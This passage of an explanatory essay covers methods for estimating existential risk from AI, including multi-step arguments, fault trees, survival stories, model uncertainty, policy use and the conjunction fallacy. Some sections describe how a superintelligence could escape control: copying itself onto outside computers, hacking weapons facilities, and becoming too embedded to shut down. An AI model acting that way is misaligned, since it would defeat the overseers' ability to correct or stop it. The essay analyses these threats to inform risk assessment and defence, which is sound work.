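The number of premises can also distort the answer. Someone who gives every premise 90%, reluctant to go higher, will arrive at 53% for an argument with six premises and 12% for one with twenty, whatever the subject. Carlsmith worried about this. He also worried that people may set the later probabilities too low because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that the check is weak, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. Using very few premises can also mislead, because a single broad premise can hide several things that all have to happen.

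### Several routes, any of which is enough

For a disjunctive argument, it is easiest to work out the chance that every route fails and subtract it from 1. If the routes are independent, so that one succeeding makes the others neither more nor less likely, the formula is:

total = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Suppose there are four routes by which AI could add existential risk: nuclear war at 0.04%, a pathogen at 1%, a takeover by AI systems at 4% and a gradual loss of control at 2%. The nuclear figure comes from the worked case of added risk over 25 years, and the other three are purely illustrative. Then:

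1 − (0.9996 × 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.98) = 6.9%

Adding the four figures gives 7.04%. This is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which two routes both succeed. Either method makes sense only if all four figures cover the same years, the same outcome and the same comparison with a world without AI. Carlsmith's 5% cannot be used here as it stands because it covers the period to 2070.

Independence is usually the weakest assumption. An AI system might release a pathogen in order to take over, and someone listing routes could easily count that case under both headings. Suppose half of the pathogen figure consists of such cases, and half of the gradual losses of control end with a takeover that is already in the 4%. If there is no other overlap, removing the duplicates gives:

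7.04 − 0.5 − 1 = 5.54%

If every case under the three smaller headings were also a takeover, the total would be 4%. The four figures alone therefore don't determine the total, which could be anywhere from 4% to 7.04%.

Routes can also share a cause, which lowers the total if it makes them more likely to occur together. Suppose governments and companies are equally likely to be careless, which doubles all four probabilities, or careful, which reduces them to zero. Each route's average probability stays the same, but the total falls from 6.9% to 6.8%. The effect is small because the probabilities are small. Ten routes at 10% each give a total of 65% if they are independent, but only 10% if shared conditions mean that either all of them occur or none do. Anyone who reaches a very high total by listing many moderately likely routes has to show that the routes are independent.

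One way to prevent double counting is to define categories that don't overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides existential outcomes into those that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. The total probability is then the sum of the probabilities of the two groups. In the four-route example, nuclear war and the pathogen would go in the first group and gradual loss of control would mostly go in the second, while takeovers would have to be split between the two.

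In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort events that kill all or nearly all humans into five categories by who intended the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, an AI system, or no one. They remark that humanity can survive only if it prevents all five, which they call a tautology. This doesn't imply that the combined risk is high. If each of the five had a probability of 0.1%, people would still have to avoid all of them, but the chance of failing would be 0.5%.

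### Whether survival or catastrophe needs more to go right

In Carlsmith's version, catastrophe is the outcome that requires a long series of things to happen. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks survival requires the long series. He has put the chance that AI ruins humanity within the lifetimes of people alive today at more than 90%, and he objected when people assumed that he must be predicting some narrow and unlikely accident. In his view, people have to succeed at several things:

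- The state of the world must allow someone to use advanced AI to make humanity safe. At least one leading developer needs enough time to do so, for example, and governments must not prevent it.
- Researchers must solve the technical problem of giving AI the intended goals, and they must notice every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it.
- The organisation that gets there first must recognise a real solution, pay attention to warning signs and keep its methods from leaking to less careful developers.

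If humanity had a 50% chance of managing each of these three difficulties, and the chances were independent, its chance of survival would be 12.5%. Soares accepts that they are not independent, because a civilisation competent enough to manage one would be more likely to manage the others. If competence settled all three together, the chance of survival would be 50%. He concludes that listing more difficulties can't reduce the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competent people will be. His estimate of the risk is above 90% mainly because he has a low opinion of that competence, and he cites the American government's handling of COVID-19 tests and protective equipment. Someone who thinks better of governments and companies can accept every item on his list and still reach a much lower estimate.

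His conclusion also depends on an AI with the wrong goals defeating humanity, a step his list omits. If the AI had only a 50% chance of doing so, the 87.5% probability of ruin in the independent case would fall to about 44%. Soares's colleagues at MIRI defend this step with the reasoning behind the chess argument, and people who reject that reasoning will not find his list persuasive.

Any conjunctive argument for catastrophe is also a disjunctive argument for survival. If catastrophe requires six steps, humanity survives when any one of them fails. Carlsmith restated his three-premise version this way in an appendix. In that version, there is a 35% chance that nobody can build the systems, a 65% chance that safe ones are not much harder to build if somebody can, and an 80% chance that people keep enough power if neither is true. Together these give about a 95% chance of survival, the same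 answer as before. Calling an argument conjunctive or disjunctive therefore doesn't show that its conclusion is likely.

A useful test is to ask, for each item on a list, whether the outcome would change if that item alone turned out differently. Carlsmith and Soares give different answers for their own lists. Carlsmith says he would feel much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that even one of his premises was false. His premises are therefore nearly necessary for the catastrophe he describes, though he allows for a few ways around them. Soares admits that his items can stand in for one another, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor cooperation between countries, and to that extent survival does not require all of them.

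### Fault trees

Most real cases combine alternative routes, any one of which is enough, with steps that must all happen. For example, AI could start a nuclear war by any one of several routes, but the war would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors also failed to recover.

Engineers draw such structures as fault trees, which they have long used to study nuclear power plants. The harm, called the top event, goes at the top, and the events and conditions that could cause it go below, joined by gates. An AND gate means that everything beneath it must happen, so the probabilities multiply, as in Carlsmith's table, where each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. An OR gate means that any one thing beneath it is enough, so the disjunctive formula applies.

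Suppose that over 25 years false warnings have a 1% chance of causing a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened, forged evidence 0.5%, unauthorised access 0.1% and fear of a rival's AI 2.4%. If these causes are independent, the OR gate gives 3.96%. If 1% of such wars prove existential, the AND gate above it gives 0.04%, which is the nuclear figure in the four-route example. The tree also helps to compare precautions. Halving the chance that fear of a rival's AI leads to war would lower the result by about 30%. Halving the share of wars from which people never recover would lower it by 50%, because that share applies to wars from all four causes.

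Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that builds more and more intelligent successors until one can dominate the world. Six conditions must all hold:

1. Superintelligence is possible by this method.
2. People build the first self-improving system.
3. Attempts to contain the AI fail.
4. Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
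5. It does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Some of these conditions, such as a project building the first system, can be met in several ways, so a tree with six required conditions can still contain many routes. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they considered many of the quantities highly uncertain and thought that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. Even without numbers, two people can use such a tree to find the condition they disagree about.

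The shape of the fault tree depends on the top event, the outcome whose probability is being estimated. In their model, Barrett and Baum assumed that an AI able to dominate the world is not a catastrophe unless it then does something catastrophic, though they did not commit themselves to that view. On the wider definition of existential risk, people who could never regain control might already have suffered an existential catastrophe. The first three conditions might then be enough for a catastrophe, and its probability would be higher even though the facts had not changed.

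### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, build their estimate from the ways in which humanity could come through. They start with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A "survival story" is a future in which one of the premises turns out to be false. There are four:

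- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

The four stories work like layers of protection, so disaster requires all of them to fail. The probability of disaster is the chance that the first layer fails, multiplied by the chance that each later layer fails if the ones before it have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Small probabilities shrink quickly when multiplied, so the result depends heavily on the estimate for each layer, ranging from 0.01% if each has a 90% chance of success to 66% if each has a 10% chance.

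Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on an earlier version of the work, argues that 6.25% is too low even for someone with no idea how strong the layers are. The best method of overseeing powerful AI may be to use other AI, which helps only if that AI has safe goals. If alignment has already failed, this kind of oversight has failed too. Suppose half of the 50% chance for oversight depended on alignment. Oversight then has only a 25% chance of working when people need it, and the result becomes:

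0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

Grossi's general point is sound, since people often estimate how well a safeguard works in normal conditions and forget that they will need it only after other safeguards have failed. His number deserves less trust because it comes from assigning equal probability to two kinds of oversight, based on a principle he calls controversial. Assigning equal probability to three kinds gives 10.4%.

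Trying to bring about one story can also make another less likely. In an example of Grossi's, a frightening incident leads to an attempted ban and AI research loses its funding, but a powerful system still emerges, mostly by improving itself, and people's methods for controlling it are outdated. A formula that treats a ban as either succeeding or failing leaves out the harm done by a failed ban. Such a formula would also leave out the harm done by an attempt at oversight that made people overconfident.

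In Cappelen and colleagues' survival stories, successful alignment is enough for humanity to survive, while for Soares it is one requirement among several. The difference matters if one company builds a safe system and another then builds an unsafe one. Anyone who thinks the safe system could protect people from the unsafe one has a reason to prefer the four layers to Soares's list, and anyone who disagrees has a reason to prefer the list.

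The four stories concern destruction by extremely powerful AI over a long time horizon. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues write of alignment failures over thousands of years, so their result isn't comparable with a probability for 2070. Even after a technical plateau, weaker AI could still produce a false missile warning, help a person make a pathogen, or contribute to the accumulating harms Kasirzadeh describes. A total estimate has to account for these dangers separately.

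### Risk outside the analysis

All of these calculations assume that the person doing them has listed the right routes and understood them correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that an analysis is wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the analysis is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

An analysis can provide only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the analysis is sound. The second half of the formula is the unmodelled risk. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand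 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. One group of researchers estimated from the retraction rate of biomedical papers that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying.

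Ord and colleagues divide the ways a study can go wrong into errors of theory, model and calculation. A study of nuclear winter relies on a theory of how smoke blocks sunlight, a model of how cities burn, and many calculations. If these had a 99%, 80% and 98% chance of being adequate, each given that the ones before it were adequate, the study would have about a 78% chance of being sound. The nuclear figure of 0.04% is based on the assumption that 1% of nuclear wars would be existential catastrophes. If that share were 1% when the science is sound and 3% when it is not, the average would be about 1.4%, and the nuclear figure would rise to nearly 0.06%.

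The Castle Bravo nuclear test is an example of a mistaken model. The United States exploded the hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in 1954. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The bomb contained two forms of lithium, and the designers believed that only lithium-6 would add to the explosion, but the lithium-7 turned into tritium, a nuclear fuel, far faster than they expected. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation, and an unknown number died. More careful arithmetic would not have corrected the prediction, because the calculation omitted the important reaction.

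Nielsen pairs the Castle Bravo story with a calculation that turned out to be correct. In 1946, physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth, and they concluded that it could not. Castle Bravo shows that outstanding scientists can overlook something deadly, but not how often they do, because people remember it for having gone wrong. It isn't direct evidence about AI either, but it is a good reason to distrust an extremely small probability that depends on one untested model.

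Correcting a moderate estimate for the chance that the analysis is unsound can raise or lower it. Suppose the analysis behind the illustrative total of 6.9% has a 70% chance of being sound. If the true risk would average 15% when the analysis is unsound, the corrected total is 9.3%. If it would average 3%, the corrected total is 5.7%. Very high estimates usually fall. Someone whose analysis puts the risk at 95%, but who sees a 20% chance that the analysis is mistaken and would put the risk at 30% in that case, should say 82%. Unlisted routes to disaster can only raise a total, but correcting mistakes about the listed routes can raise or lower it, and people may also have overlooked ways to survive, which would lower it.

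It is hard to choose a probability for survival stories nobody has thought of. Grossi considers adding a fifth layer, "other survival stories", to the four. At 50%, it halves the risk from 6.25% to about 3.1%. But if there were four unknown stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk would fall to 0.4%. Nobody knows how many there are or how they would affect the known ones, so nobody can say which figure is right. The chance that an analysis contains a mistake is easier to estimate, because people can look at how often similar work has been wrong. They can also commission a second analysis that relies on different assumptions. If each analysis had a 10% chance of a serious flaw and the flaws were independent, both would be flawed only 1% of the time. Two studies that use the same smoke model would offer much less reassurance.

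### Whether governments should use these totals

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is a record of similar past events, which insurers use to price the risk of car accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is a dependable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nothing comparable exists for technology and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which they say produces "feelings dressed up as numbers".

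Narayanan and Kapoor cite a forecasting tournament from late 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. A good record on other questions can't show whom to believe, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters for exaggerating rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

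Data on the harm AI has done so far would not settle how large the risk is either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend in deaths caused by AI would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but that the trend would be based on present technology rather than the future technology people worry about.

The objection is a strong reason not to treat 5% or 10% as a measurement, but a weaker reason to leave probabilities out of policy. A government that does nothing is also judging the risk low enough to ignore, with the same lack of evidence. Often a government only needs to know whether the risk is above some threshold. Suppose it would pay for a cheap safeguard at any risk above 0.1%. The experts' and superforecasters' medians are both above that, so their disagreement wouldn't affect the decision. For a drastic measure, such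 as halting AI development everywhere, the threshold might fall in the middle of the disputed range, and the overall estimates would be little help.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, rightly, that a government acting on such probabilities has to be able to explain them to the public, because a probability carries no authority by itself. A set of steps such as Carlsmith's comes closer to an explanation than a single number, because people can dispute a particular step and propose another figure for it. Carlsmith offered his numbers mainly to make disagreement more productive and advised holding them very lightly.

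Nielsen considers the whole idea of a "probability of doom" badly misleading, because what happens depends on what people choose to do. He became frustrated when people at AI companies, who have the most influence over the risk, used the phrase fatalistically, as if their own decisions had no effect on the number.

A probability can help people decide what to do, so it need not be fatalistic. A doctor may tell a patient that his chance of a heart attack within ten years is 20%, or 10% if he stops smoking, to help him choose. Similarly, if someone thinks the total risk from AI is 8% with no new safeguards and 3% with a certain set of them, she estimates that those safeguards would reduce the risk by 5 percentage points. A single total averages the two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks people are to adopt the safeguards. Nielsen's criticism therefore applies fully to a total given alone,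 but much less to one given with the choices it assumes.

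## Revising the total when one danger is ruled out

An estimate of total existential risk from AI should fall when someone shows that one route to catastrophe can't work, or when a government blocks that route. How far it should fall depends on how much the route contributed to the total and whether another could take its place.

### What a refutation removes

The four illustrative routes combined above were nuclear war at 0.04%, a pathogen at 1%, a takeover by AI systems at 4% and a gradual loss of control at 2%. Together they came to 6.90%. If a critic proved that AI could not add any existential risk through nuclear war, the calculation would lose one factor:

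1 − (0.99 × 0.96 × 0.98) = 6.86%

The critic would have won the whole argument about nuclear weapons and lowered the total by 0.04 percentage points.

The same proof would matter much more to someone who worries mainly about nuclear war. Suppose she puts nuclear war at 5%, and a pathogen and a takeover at 0.5% each. Her total is 5.95%, which falls to 1.00% without nuclear war. She can't fairly reply that AI might destroy humanity in some other way, because she has already counted the other ways and judged them unlikely. If she is only 90% sure that the critic is right, a tenth of her nuclear figure remains and her total is about 1.5%.

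The critic's reason for ruling out one route can also change the estimates for others. A proof based on the number of warheads in the world would not affect the estimate for pathogens. But suppose the critic shows that AI could not start a nuclear war because it is bad at deceiving people. RAND listed deception among the four capabilities an AI would need to cause extinction, so the finding would also lower the estimated chance of a takeover. If it halved that figure, the total would fall from 6.90% to 4.92%, and nearly all of the drop would come from the takeover route, which the critic had not mentioned.

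People also subtract too much from the total when they rule out one danger. In *ASI existential risk* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Nielsen (2025) argues that many people find a takeover by rogue AI implausible and then dismiss existential risk from AI altogether. Ruling out a takeover would more than halve the four-route total but still leave 3.02%. Nielsen thinks the underlying danger is the power that AI confers, whether people or machines wield it.

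### Adversaries that change route

Defending against one danger does not make an unrelated accident more likely. When laboratories screen orders for DNA, for example, the chance of a false missile alarm does not rise. A government that makes its warning systems reliable therefore removes nearly all of the risk that false alarms contributed.

An adversary can substitute another route when one is closed. Nielsen describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leaders tried to bring about an apocalypse in the 1990s. They worked on chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and bought a sheep station in Australia to prospect for uranium. Keeping uranium from them would not have prevented their attacks with the nerve gas sarin.

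Suppose an adversary has five independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working. If it can try them all, it fails only when all five routes fail. The probability of that is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so it succeeds 83% of the time. The table compares this adversary with one that gets a single attempt and can't tell beforehand which routes will work.

| Routes still open | Adversary can try every open route | Adversary gets one attempt |
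|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Closing one of the five routes lowers the adversary's chance of success from 83% to 76%, not to the 67% or so that a defender might expect if each route seemed to account for a fifth of the danger. The drop is smaller because in more than half of the cases in which the closed route would have worked, at least one of the others would have worked too. Closing the last route lowers the chance of success by 30 percentage points, compared with 7 for the first. Defenders may therefore see little benefit until they have closed most of the routes, and they see none against the adversary with one attempt until they have closed them all.

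These percentages apply only if such an adversary exists. If the chance of one existing were 5%, the risk would be 4.2% with all five routes open, 3.8% with four and 1.5% with one.

In practice, routes are rarely equally likely to succeed, which often helps the defender. If an adversary with one attempt has a route that works 30% of the time and a second-best route that works 5% of the time, closing the first reduces the danger by five-sixths. A small group with one skilled chemist may have no second route. Failed attempts can also expose an adversary before it has tried everything. A superintelligence would probably have more alternatives and fail less often, so closing a single route would do less to stop it than to stop a small group.

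### Steps that many routes share

Suppose all five routes require an AI to copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control. If better security halves the chance that the AI succeeds in this, the adversary's chance of success falls from 83% to 42%. Closing three of the five routes instead would only lower it to 51%. Better security also protects against routes nobody has thought of, provided they require the same step.

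MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposals for governing AI gives a broader example. It recommends an "off switch", a way for governments to monitor the development of the most advanced AI and halt it if necessary. Countries could build it without first agreeing that a halt is needed, and a disaster they recognised as a warning might then persuade them to use it. MIRI thinks the same powers would reduce the risks from terrorism and from instability between countries, so people who doubt that AI will ever seek power could still want an off switch.

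An off switch that halted AI development would not by itself take away the models people already have, so it would do little to stop someone from using them to make a pathogen.

Relying on a defence at one shared step also concentrates the danger in the cases where that defence fails. If the security in the example failed 20% of the time, all five routes would be open whenever it failed, and the adversary would succeed 17% of the time overall. If defenders had also closed four of the routes, the overall figure would be 6%. Protecting a shared step reduces the risk more than closing any one route, but the other defences still reduce it further.

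### Chances to intervene

Some critics think people will have so many chances to stop a dangerous AI that the risk is small. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI that was killing them and turn off the computers, though he has since called AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument behind such remarks. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints, and people could intervene at each of them:

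1. They decide whether to build it.
2. They decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs.
3. They decide whether to automate the whole economy.
4. They decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
5. They can shut it down if it becomes a threat.

The second and third checkpoints come from an essay by the AI researcher Blake Richards and colleagues. They argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and computer chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, and would therefore want to keep people alive until machines could do all the work.

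Swoboda and colleagues think the last four checkpoints offer little protection, because by then the superintelligence would already exist. It could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons facilities, and store copies of itself in many places. It could also make itself so important to power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption. Nielsen makes a similar point about Facebook and X, which would be hard to turn off even if they did more harm than good, because society relies on them and powerful people benefit from them.

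This reply assumes that great capability would bring power, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. It also assumes that people would reach the checkpoints only after building a superintelligence. But governments can already decide how much access to give weaker systems, and their choices will determine what a later system can reach. One discouraging precedent is Dead Hand, which Nielsen says the Soviet Union designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if an attack killed its leaders.

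Swoboda and colleagues consider the first checkpoint more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to stop anyone from building it. New abilities have often surprised developers, who still understand little about how their models work. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down the danger. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI, and none of the leading companies paused. That is only modest evidence of what they would do after a serious accident.

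Counting checkpoints can also make people look safer than they are. If they had an independent 50% chance of stopping the danger at each of five checkpoints, they would miss all five only 3% of the time. But a misjudgement at one checkpoint is likely to recur at the next. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people never recognise the danger at all, and that otherwise the checkpoints are independent. The chance of missing all five is then:

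0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5⁵) = 22.5%

Even if the reconstructed argument is right that people can prevent the catastrophe, they may not do so. The checkpoints are more useful as a list of decisions to prepare for than as a reason for a low estimate.

### Defending against one hazard at a time

Governments can also defend against particular hazards, whatever role AI plays in them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue for this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They favour resilience, a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, over attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

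They compare those attempts with the control of nuclear weapons, which has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military action. That control has been at least partly enforceable because fissile material is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the main techniques are widely known and rivals can match the best systems within months. A single technical advance that made models cheaper to train could defeat a policy that depended on keeping them scarce.

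Their model is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, people paid researchers to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and installed patches faster, rather than restricting access to computers. Programs that automatically find software flaws at a scale no person could match have been freely available for years, and defenders came to rely on them. During the transition, however, fifteen-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines.

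Recommended measures for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by attempting an attack. These measures would be useful even if AI gave attackers no help. So would those recommended by RAND's Michael Vermeer, such as reducing the number of nuclear weapons and improving pandemic surveillance. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the RAND team considered pandemics a bigger extinction threat than nuclear war, which is a reason to put disease first if money is short.

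Preventing a particular danger can be worthwhile even when it barely changes the total estimate. For example, preventing a nuclear war could save hundreds of millions of lives.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires many agencies to work together and that the US government is not very good at this. Their argument is also mostly about misuse by people, whose resources are limited, and is less convincing against an AI that could look for the weakest defence. The Existential Risk Observatory complains in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND's advice discourages a precautionary pause. But defending against each hazard is compatible with a pause, and someone who thinks an AI takeover is the main danger has reason to want both.

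### Dangers missing from the list

A government can prepare for a particular hazard only if someone has identified it. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

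The main example in Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In this world, the physicist Leo Szilard thinks of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass turn out to be enough to set one off. Governments might ban nuclear physics, but they could not eliminate glass and metal, and somebody would leak or rediscover the secret. A few people willing to destroy cities would then have the means.

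Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually reach a level at which the devastation of civilisation is extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from carrying out illegal acts, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

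That threshold is well below an existential catastrophe, and the hypothesis includes no date for the dangerous technology's arrival, so even if it is true, it doesn't provide a probability that could be used directly in a total estimate. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He recommends targeted measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA for everyone else, but says they offer only partial protection against some such technologies. General protection would require much stronger global governance and constant surveillance of everyone. Those powers would be dangerous in themselves, and few people would accept them without knowing whether the hypothesis is true.

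In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls a cheap and simple way to destroy the world a "recipe for ruin" and gives an example of how one could go unsuspected. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which normally puts fires out, and with sand made of magnesium under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once they understood enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could set the planet alight. Nielsen has not checked the example in detail.

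Experts have also failed to foresee dangers in the past. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and advised President Truman during the Second World War, said the atomic bomb would never go off and that he was speaking as an expert in explosives. The bomb depended on physics that was only a few decades old.

Mirror bacteria are a more recent addition to the list. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things mostly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise it and that it could spread unchecked, driving many species to extinction. Nobody has made one, but scientists were working on some of the basic components until many of them joined a public warning in *Science* in 2024 and abandoned the work. Few people had recognised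 the danger before then, so a list of biological hazards from 2020 would probably have left it out.

The case shows that a list of hazards can be missing something very serious, but also that scientists can spot a danger and stop years before anyone builds it. Nielsen considers this ability to deal with problems as they arise the best reply to worries like his. He notes that it worked for the hole in the ozone layer, and he expects it to keep working in the short term. But he doubts whether institutions could keep up if AI compressed centuries of discovery into a few years.

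Suppose the four-route example also has an unlisted fifth route with a probability of 2%, which raises the total to 8.8%. If defences then halve the risk from each of the four known routes but don't affect the fifth, the total falls to 5.4%. This is a reduction of nearly two-fifths, compared with about half without the fifth route, so defending against known hazards is still well worth doing. Some defences would also help against the unknown hazard. The ability to develop vaccines quickly is useful against a disease nobody predicted, and food reserves are useful after almost any disaster that leaves survivors.

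### When one defence makes another danger worse

So far, closing a route has at worst achieved nothing. It can also increase the total. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, discusses this problem in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026). He sorts the ways in which AI could turn out very badly into five overlapping families:

- People misuse AI to cause a catastrophe.
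- AI systems disempower people or harm them on a massive scale.
- A few people use AI to concentrate power in their own hands.
- Authoritarian countries gain power over democracies.
- A "hot mess" of smaller problems adds up to disaster without any single cause.

Some of these dangers are reasons to control AI more tightly, such as by limiting the best models to governments and trusted companies. But if only a few people have those models, they can gain a great advantage over everyone else. The danger of concentrated power is therefore a reason for wide access and more transparency instead.

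Suppose that restricting access halves the pathogen risk in the four-route example from 1% to 0.5%, but creates a 0.6% chance that a small group takes permanent control of the world, which would also be an existential catastrophe. The total would rise from 6.90% to 6.99%, even though the policy reduced the pathogen risk as intended.

Barak thinks a hot mess is the most likely way for things to go badly, and his example ends in war. People blame AI for job losses, and public hostility slows data centre construction. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic, and the US government responds by keeping new models from the public. Companies and the military continue to use them in secret. China starts a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. In this story, withholding models to prevent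 misuse makes each side more afraid of the other's AI. Barak also suggests that nuclear powers might use their weapons early if they expected defensive technology to make them useless, so an effective missile defence could be dangerous while it was being built.

The story shows how dangers can interact, but it is a rough outline with many steps and does not show that this sequence is likely. Barak's employer sells access to AI, which is a reason to examine his preference for wide access carefully. But his concern about concentrated power does not depend on that preference, and it applies to AI companies as well as governments.

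A halt to AI development would block a step that many routes to catastrophe share, but it could have side effects. Companies that had to stop training new models but could keep selling existing ones might compete harder for customers during the halt. Inspections strict enough to enforce the halt could give inspectors a lot of power. Barak still thinks a halt that governments could verify should be among the options, and that research into verification is important.

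He expects some measures to help in most of his scenarios, and ranks research into making AI safe and controllable first. Nielsen disagrees about that research, arguing in *ASI existential risk* that work on making AI do what its developers want also makes AI easier to sell, which speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities that other people can misuse. The two positions depend partly on which route carries more risk. In the four-route example, safety research that reduced the takeover figure from 4% to 3% would still lower the total if it raised the pathogen figure from 1% to 1.5%, but not if it raised that figure to 2.5%.

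## Correcting for the effect of vivid detail

All these calculations start from someone's judgement of how likely a route is, and that judgement depends partly on how much detail the person has heard. A detailed story about AI starting a nuclear war can make such a war seem more likely, even though each added detail is one more thing that has to come true. People who hear about a few routes also tend to forget that there may be others, which leads them to underestimate the total risk.

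### Why a longer story can seem more likely

Under the conjunction rule of probability, two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. "AI forges a missile warning and a nuclear war follows" can't be more probable than "a nuclear war happens", because every future that fits the first description also fits the second.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people readily break this rule. In their best-known experiment, 142 undergraduates read about an imaginary woman called Linda, who was outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then chose whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most of them (85%) chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank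 teller. When people were told only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost all of them obeyed the rule. The students seem to have judged how well each answer fitted Linda rather than how probable it was.

Professional forecasters made a similar error about world politics. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them working analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, averaging 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though relations could also have been suspended without an invasion.

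The same thing happened with natural disasters. In a survey of 245 students, half estimated an average 2.2% chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. The other half estimated an average 3.1% chance that a California earthquake would cause such a flood.

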